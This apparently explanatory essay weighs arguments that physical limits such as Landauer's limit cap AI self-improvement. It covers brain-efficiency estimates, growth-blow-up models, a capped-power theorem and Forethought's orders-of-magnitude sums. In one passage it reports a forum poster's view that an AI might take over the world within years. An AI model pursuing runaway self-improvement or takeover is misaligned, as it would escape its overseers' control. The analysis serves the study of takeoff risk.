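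The Landauer cap on learning for a machine that reuses its memory is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, and Takahashi and Hayashi think the cap on control is plausibly of the same order. They call these values "conceptual yardsticks" because they are far beyond current hardware. The measures are meant for comparing systems on the same test with the same accounting, since the result depends on what counts as hidden structure and which energy the tester includes. They also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at a goal.

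Their worked example shows how much depends on such choices. It compares two small language models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, trained on the same 300 billion tokens. On the LAMBADA test, the larger model needed 2.98 bits per token and the smaller one 3.44, a difference of 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens of test text. Training the larger model took about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so each extra joule saved about 0.1 bit.

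That is more than 21 orders of magnitude below the cap. But the gap does not measure how much better AI training could get, because the number of test tokens was arbitrary. Testing the same two models on a trillion tokens instead of a billion would have given 100 bits per joule.

### The brain's operations per second

The human brain is a firmer reference point, because it has human-level ability and researchers know roughly how much power it uses. The usual figure is 20 watts. *Information Thermodynamics*, a review, gives 10 to 20, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12. At 20 watts and 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit allows

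20 joules per second ÷ (2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joule per bit) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

The brain's actual rate of computation is much harder to estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusted most starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Each synapse receives a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

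Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The table compares these figures with Colossus 2, which does up to 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers.

| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Carlsmith's view | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
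|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the plausible range | 5 × 10¹¹ | 290 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Probably enough | 5 × 10¹³ | 2.9 million |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the plausible range | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 29,000 |
| 10²¹ | Under 10% chance that it takes more | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 3 |

The last column counts only arithmetic at peak speed. A real system would also need enough memory, fast enough connections and software that perhaps nobody yet knows how to write. Colossus 2 manages 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule of IT power. By Carlsmith's middle figure, the brain is about 22 times as efficient as that, but by his lowest plausible figure it is about a fifth as efficient.

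Carlsmith gave an example of how counting parts can mislead. An NVIDIA V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip actually does about 10¹⁴, which is 200,000 times less. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s based on counting synapses could be too high for the same reason, or too low if nerve cells do more complicated work than the models assume. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that FLOPs may be the wrong way to measure a nervous system's speed.

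*Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) points out that brains learn throughout life on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in thirty years. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at Colossus 2's peak efficiency would use about 12 gigawatt-hours, or 2,300 times as much. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because evolution did part of the work before birth and a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes.

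### How close the brain is to its own limit

If brains were close to the physical limit of efficiency, a machine that matched the brain would have little room to become more efficient. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about AI, put the gap between the brain and the limit at about six orders of magnitude. Cannell argued in his essay that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size.

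He argued that a reliable bit takes about one electronvolt to store and switch, roughly 50 times Landauer's minimum. He treated a wire as a chain of pieces about a nanometre long, each dissipating that energy for every bit that passes, so signals in a brain-sized network would need up to a watt. He also assumed that a synapse does the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication with analogue signals, which needs about 100,000 charged particles to keep the noise down. Synapses would then add another 0.1 to 1 watt. He put the brain's power at about 10 watts, not far above the total.

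The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that Cannell's limits are engineering limits. DaemonicSigil argued that a machine can recover most of the energy used to represent a bit, and that moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. The multiplication a synapse performs could also be done digitally. DaemonicSigil put the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication at under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version.

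That minimum is too low for ordinary chips because it counts only the input bits. With 320 gates that each dissipate one electronvolt, the multiplication would take 320 electronvolts. That is still about a twentieth of Cannell's figure, but it leaves out the energy of the wires between the gates, which he would add.

Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and agreed he should say so more carefully. He saw reversible computing as the work of one researcher and a few students. By 2025, Vaire's test chip had recovered part of its energy on ordinary silicon, but not enough to show whether the method is practical.

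The wire argument had a more basic problem. In 2023 an admirer of the essay offered a prize for checking it, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He initially found DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing. Then a participant called spxtr worked through a counterexample using a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. The cable turns 0.906 watt of a one-watt signal into heat and can carry at most 160 billion bits a second:

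0.906 watt ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 100,000 millimetres) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joule per bit per millimetre

Cannell's minimum for a wire was about 10⁻¹⁴, some 180 times higher. The physicist Steven Byrnes explained that this was wrong because when the voltage on a short wire rises smoothly, it rises along the whole wire at once, so no piece has to copy a bit from its neighbour and no information is lost.

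The capacitance of real chip wires supports the same conclusion. At 2 picofarads per centimetre, charging and discharging a millimetre of wire takes about 10⁻¹³ joule at 0.7 volt, which is close to Cannell's figure for reliable signals. At 0.1 volt it takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joule, a fifth of his figure for that voltage.

In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organiser says he once gave a talk on Cannell's view but became "much more skeptical". He called himself a layman and awarded the prizes for new technical arguments, so the result is not an expert verdict. He still thought many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs between size, speed and energy were sensible.

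Biological measurements also suggest that brains use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Simon Laughlin and colleagues found that blowflies use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joule per bit of visual information (*Brain activity and cognition*). That is 17 million times the minimum, although the figure varies between types of nerve cell. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to send about five bits, and he thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert presumed from the brain's huge energy needs that evolution had made it highly efficient. Evolution, however, could only improve on designs made of living cells.

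Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate that the brain does 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and spends only 1.26 times Landauer's minimum on computing and communication. They got both numbers by simulating small groups of nerve cells, some with only five cells, counting the distinct patterns of activity that the cells could settle into, and scaling the result up to 86 billion cells. However, the brain doesn't necessarily use all of these patterns to compute. The estimated speed is also far too low to account for the brain's whole power supply, because even at 64 erasures per FLOP it would need only about 6% of the erasures that 20 watts allows at Landauer's minimum.

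This dispute matters for how much more efficient a brain-like machine could become, but much less for how much thinking a large facility could power. Even if Cannell were right that no machine could match a person on less than 20 watts, the 1,246 megawatts at Colossus 2 could run 62 million machines at that limit. The world's electricity in 2025 could run about 180 billion, or more than 20 for every person alive. The ceiling for a single data centre is therefore far above human-level ability. Whether 62 million artificial brains would amount to a large workforce or to something far more capable than any person depends on their software and how well they could work together, and there is no accepted formula for converting operations into intelligence.

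## Judging arguments that physics stops self-improvement

People use physical limits to argue for several conclusions about self-improving AI. The most modest is that an AI system's abilities have some maximum. Others are that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, or that it has to be slow. Every such argument depends on a limit to the available energy or matter. Most also depend on an assumption that doesn't come from physics, about how well software can use those resources.

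### A maximum without a number

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy argues for the modest conclusion that no system can go on improving forever. Software needs hardware, and hardware must obey the physical limits that Bremermann, Lloyd and others calculated. He leaves their numbers outside the scope of his paper.

His limit assumes that all the matter in the universe is available, so it excludes almost nothing. He calls it a definite upper limit on achievable intelligence and adds that we are obviously far from it. Yampolskiy accepts that the limit excludes very little, and says that a system that reached the limits would still look like a superintelligence to us.

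He also compares self-improvement to perpetual motion. If intelligence is a resource like energy, he suggests, a system cannot make more of it, just as a machine cannot run forever without fuel. But conservation of energy limits only how many joules a machine can get, not how much it can do with each one, and AI chips have been doing about 40% more per joule each year.

Yampolskiy thinks software may run into bigger obstacles than hardware. For example, programmers have solved checkers, so no amount of intelligence can improve on the best play. He also describes a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains would stop. The program would end up about 24% faster on the same hardware. Self-improvement can stop this way far from any physical limit, for reasons other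 than physics.

His definition of recursive self-improvement excludes buying more memory or faster processors, because this doesn't make a system better at improving itself. The distinction is reasonable, but every purchase still raises the ceiling on what the system can compute. Using the definition in an argument about ceilings therefore makes the hardware seem more fixed than it is.

### Growth that reaches infinity

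Many models of self-improvement use one equation, which Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines in detail. If A measures an AI system's ability, then

rate of growth of A = k × Aʳ

where k is a constant and r describes the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, doubling A doubles its rate of growth, and A grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up or a singularity.

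If r is 2, k is 1 per year and A starts at 1, then A reaches infinity after exactly one year. It has grown tenfold with 36 days left, a thousandfold with nine hours left and a millionfold with 32 seconds left.

Nothing physical can become infinite, and Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field believes AI will. Researchers expect growth to follow the equation for a while and then level off. If the real system in this example levelled off at a million times its starting ability, the equation would describe it well until the last minute or so of the year. Growth must therefore level off at or below a physical ceiling, but the ceiling is no evidence against very fast growth before then.

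The value of r does not depend on physics either. Ord describes how economists derive it for a fixed amount of computing hardware. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. This gives

r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ is at most 1 and measures how well extra researchers add to each other's work, while β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3 and growth in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential, even though the hardware is the same. Ord notes that the model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of AI labour, rather than of intelligence.

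### The theorem about capped power

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari tried to show when physics rules out a blow-up. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, they start from the power a facility draws and subtract what it loses to power conversion, cooling and leakage. Landauer's limit turns the remaining power P into a maximum number of erased bits per second. They then multiply by σ, the most capability that a system can gain per erased bit:

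rate of improvement ≤ Φ(I) × φ, where φ = σP ÷ (kT ln 2)

I is the system's capability, and Φ(I) describes how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by Φ(I) and adding up over time gives

∫ dI/Φ(I) ≤ ∫ φ dt

For capability to reach infinity, the integral on the left has to run to I = ∞. If that integral is infinite (Osgood's condition), the right side would have to be infinite too. If the facility has only finite power, the right side is finite, so capability stays finite at every date.

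The proof is correct, but it does not require the power to stay capped. The right side is finite over any finite period even if the operator doubles the power every year. The condition therefore holds both for a system that keeps building data centres and for one that never adds chips.

The condition on the left side is harder to meet. The integral is infinite if Φ(I) grows in proportion to I or more slowly, or is one of a few slightly faster functions such as I log I. It is finite if Φ(I) is I², or even I to the power 1.1. The table shows the case where the inequality is an equality, capability starts at 1 and φ starts at 0.1 per year.

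| Feedback Φ(I) | Constant power | Power that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| I | Never infinite; 2.7 times the start after ten years | Never infinite; 10⁶⁴ times the start after ten years |
| I to the power 1.1 | Infinite after 100 years | Infinite after 6.1 years |
| I to the power 1.5 | Infinite after 20 years | Infinite after 3.9 years |
| I² | Infinite after 10 years | Infinite after 3.0 years |

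Fixed power doesn't prevent a blow-up in the lower three rows, and halving the power would only double the times in the middle column. In the top row, a system whose power doubles every year never blows up but grows by 64 orders of magnitude in a decade. Whether capability becomes infinite depends on the assumption about feedback, and the theorem allows almost any finite amount of growth.

Jafari and colleagues state the feedback condition and note that strong enough feedback causes a blow-up "even with frozen resources". They are less careful in their list of highlights, where they promise to show when physical limits "alone guarantee no runaway", because physical limits alone never guarantee that.

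The proof's conclusion does not depend on the size of Landauer's limit. If kT ln 2 were a trillion times smaller, φ would be a trillion times larger but still finite. The proof also needs σ to be finite, but physics gives no value for σ. A better training method could get more capability from the same number of erased bits, and a reversible machine could do any number of operations for each bit it erased.

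The choice of scale causes another problem. Jafari and colleagues measure capability by how far a system's losses on a set of tests have fallen, on a logarithmic scale, and they assume that each loss has a floor. Capability on that scale can never become infinite, however much power the system has or however strong the feedback is. For example, the training formula that Hoffmann's team fitted gives a loss of 2.79 bits for a model with 70 billion parameters, and a floor of 2.44 bits. Capability could rise from there by at most the natural logarithm of 2.79 ÷ 2.44, or about 0.13.

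Ord gives an opposite example, in which a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, even though its reliability has only risen to 100%. Whether an AI's ability can be infinite may depend only on how we measure it.

The paper also makes a mistake about growing resources. In one case study, the company's capital grows so fast that it becomes infinite at a finite date. Jafari and colleagues claim that capability would still stay finite if feedback were linear. But linear feedback makes capability grow as the exponential of ∫ φ dt, and they have just said that this integral becomes infinite by that date, so capability would too. Physics does rule out this scenario, because nobody can obtain infinite power by any date.

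One proposed test for a coming blow-up is to measure the feedback exponent and check whether it is above 1. By the proposal's own formula, distinguishing an exponent of 1.1 from 1 would take around 620 independent measurements, if the noise were as large as the spread in the data and the test met the usual statistical standards. Ord makes the more basic objection that whether a model blows up depends on its feedback at every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm a blow-up nor rule one out.

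### Landauer's limit as a brake on fast takeoff

Some people argue from physics that AI will improve slowly, whatever level it finally reaches. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, makes the case in roughly these steps:

1. Intelligence depends on computation more than on algorithms.
2. Computers can already get very close to Landauer's limit. At best, a personal computer drawing 300 watts could do perhaps ten times as much computation as the brain.
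3. An AI slightly smarter than people therefore cannot become far smarter in hours or weeks by rewriting itself. It has to obtain more energy and hardware, which takes years.
4. Only quantum or other reversible computers could avoid this, and the poster doubts that they will be practical before 2100.

The budget here is the energy the system already has, and the second step is wrong by a wide margin. At 320 erasures per 8-bit FLOP, 300 watts at Landauer's limit would allow about 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. NVIDIA's B300 chips do about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per 300 watts, roughly 300,000 times less. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, the chips' rate already matches one brain, and the rate at Landauer's limit would match about 330,000. The poster's figure of ten seems to come from Cannell's disputed essay on the brain.

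The first commenter to object said that an AI can improve a great deal without new hardware if its training has been inefficient. If a training method wastes 99% of its computation, a method that wastes none would provide 100 times the effective compute on the same chips and electricity. Landauer's limit caps the number of bit erasures, so it cannot rule out gains from using those erasures more efficiently.

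The poster answered that systems trained according to known scaling laws would still need more energy. Others pointed out that a scaling law describes one method of machine learning and that a better design might have a better exponent. Halving the gap between a model's loss and its floor takes around 100 times as much computation with the exponent of about −0.15 in the formula from Hoffmann's team. An exponent of −0.3 would reduce that to ten times.

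The first commenter also thought that bounds from fundamental physics were too loose to be useful. Multiplying Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram by the Earth's mass gives a cap for an Earth-sized computer, which the commenter put at 3 × 10⁶⁵ operations per second. In a footnote, the commenter gave the correct figure, 3 × 10⁷⁵, and asked whether anyone had noticed the error. The commenter's point was that a cap ten orders of magnitude higher or lower would not change any conclusion about AI.

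The poster replied that they meant conventional computers, for which Landauer's limit is far tighter than Lloyd's. They also said that an AI might still take over the world within several years. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about whether to expect change over days or years.

Part of the post's argument is correct. A system that has used up its software improvements does have to obtain more hardware, which takes time to build. The delay depends on how quickly people or robots can build chip factories and power plants. This would be just as true if Landauer's limit were a billion times lower, so the limit doesn't support this part of the argument.

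### Forethought's sum

Forethought tried to estimate how far improvement could go through three routes. AI could improve its own software on existing hardware, design better chips that get more computation from the same energy, and help to build more chips and power plants. Each is a feedback loop, because the resulting AI is better at the next round of work.

The table gives Forethought's estimate for each loop, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, next to an alternative range. For software, the range is Forethought's own. The chip range measures gains from the efficiency of Colossus 2 and assumes ordinary gates that erase 320 bits per FLOP. Its low end assumes very reliable gates, and its high end assumes gates at Landauer's minimum. The range for energy on Earth assumes that AI gets 10–30% of the output of solar panels covering a tenth of the land.

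| Source of growth | What stays fixed | Forethought's estimate | Alternative range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Hardware and energy | 13 | 9–17 |
| Better chips | Energy | 6 | 4.0–5.7 |
| More chips, using energy on Earth | The planet | 5 | 3.5–4.0 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | The solar system | 9 more | 11.8 more |
| Total on Earth | | 24 | 17–27 |
| Total with the Sun | | 33 | 28–39 |

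Software is both the largest term in the total for Earth and the least certain. Forethought estimated that a person uses 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning. It then assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's computations were as useful as a person's, a person would learn about 100,000 times (five orders of magnitude) as efficiently as the model.

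The rest of the gain comes from learning more efficiently than people do. People spend only a small part of their time on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Evolution also had to build brains out of living cells, and people can share ideas only through language. Forethought estimated that machines free of these restrictions could learn 4 to 12 orders of magnitude more efficiently than people. That brings the total to between 9 and 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

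Each step in this estimate could be off by a lot. Ostrovsky puts the training of a recent leading model at about 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times less than Forethought assumed. If a model of that size matched a person, the gap would be two orders of magnitude instead of five, and the range for software would be 6 to 14 orders of magnitude. The figure for human learning is also uncertain by about two orders of magnitude in either direction, because it depends on how many FLOP/s the brain does. The 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for doing better than people are a judgement that physics can't narrow.

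Landauer's limit affects only the chip term in Forethought's estimate. If chips had already reached the limit, the total for Earth would fall from 24 orders of magnitude to 18. Anyone who claims that this limit will stop self-improvement therefore has to explain why software and extra hardware would add so little.

Forethought also adds up the terms for three kinds of intelligence explosion. Software improvements alone could raise effective compute by 13 orders of magnitude. Adding better chip designs raises the total to 19, and adding chip production as well raises it to 24 or 33.

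Forethought was less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. It set aside human constraints and warned that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit did. It also thought the limits for software and chips might be higher than it estimated, since its total excludes reversible computing, for example.

Adding orders of magnitude means multiplying the gains, but in practice one gain can interfere with another. If memory didn't improve, for example, a chip would lose most of the benefit of a 200-fold gain in its arithmetic. The total also measures effective compute, and nobody knows how much more capable an AI would become with 10²⁴ times as much.

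### A minimum time for each round

Ord gives a reason to doubt a blow-up even if there is no physical ceiling. Self-improvement happens in rounds, because a system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start on the next one. The standard equation instead treats growth as continuous, as if every tiny gain fed back immediately.

If each round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date, however strong the feedback. Ord proves that a model of this kind blows up only if both of these conditions hold:

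- The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on add up to two years, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ year add up without limit.
- The gains from all the rounds together have no limit. They need not grow, and adding the same amount each time is enough.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case that meets both conditions. If AI systems did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would take half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, speed would become infinite after four years.

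Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the time each round of self-improvement takes towards zero. The loops he lists range from seconds (improving the software around a model) through months (improving how a model trains) to decades (replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips). The fast loops cover only a small part of the work, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slow ones advance too.

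The next table applies Solomonoff's assumption to effective compute. The first doubling takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, until the doubling time reaches the minimum in the left column. The other columns give the total time to reach three of Forethought's limits.

| Shortest possible doubling | Years to grow by 13 orders of magnitude | Years for 24 | Years for 33 |
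|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One week | 4.7 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| One month | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| One year | 44 | 81 | 111 |

If the minimum doubling time is a year, going from 24 to 33 orders of magnitude takes 30 more years. If it is a week, it takes seven more months. Knowing a physical limit therefore does little to help predict when growth would end unless we also know how long each doubling takes. The lower rows also depend on software, factories and power plants all keeping up, which is hard to believe for a doubling every week.

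Ord finds it plausible that ability will first grow exponentially at a speed that people set. Growth would then accelerate as rounds of improvement get shorter, settle into a faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Only the last of these phases requires a ceiling on ability.

Growth without a blow-up can still be extremely fast. In the earlier example with r = 2, if the feedback acts only once a year, each year's ability is the previous year's plus its square. Ability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3 million. After seven years it passes 10²⁶, beyond Forethought's limit for the Earth. In another of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold, and it would not blow up at any date.

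Ord adds that self-improvement could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times faster, since that would mean a decade of ordinary progress every year. But in an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he said self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an explosion, stressing the word "probably".

### Checking a claim that physics stops AI

These questions help to find the weak point in such a claim:

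1. **What is supposed to stop?** It could be the level an AI reaches, a blow-up in a model, or fast growth. A proof that ability stays finite allows it to grow by 64 orders of magnitude in a decade.
2. **What is the budget, and why can't the system enlarge it?** If the conclusion holds only for one machine, it is about that machine.
3. **Does the limit apply to the hardware?** For Landauer's limit, ask how many erased bits per FLOP the argument assumes.
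4. **How far away is the limit now?** A limit that is thousands of times above present chips can't explain a slowdown this year.
5. **What could better software do on the same hardware?** If the argument leaves this out, it assumes that present methods are close to the best possible.
6. **How strong is the feedback?** Change the exponent from 0.9 to 1.1. If a blow-up appears, the result depends on a number that nobody has measured that precisely.
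7. **How long does one round take?** A minimum of a month or a year may slow growth more than any physical ceiling.
8. **Does the physical constant matter?** Make kT ln 2 a thousand times larger or smaller. If the conclusion doesn't change, it doesn't come from Landauer's limit.
9. **What could an AI do at the ceiling?** If the ceiling allows millions of systems that each match a person, it gives little reassurance to anyone worried about AI that is merely as capable as people.
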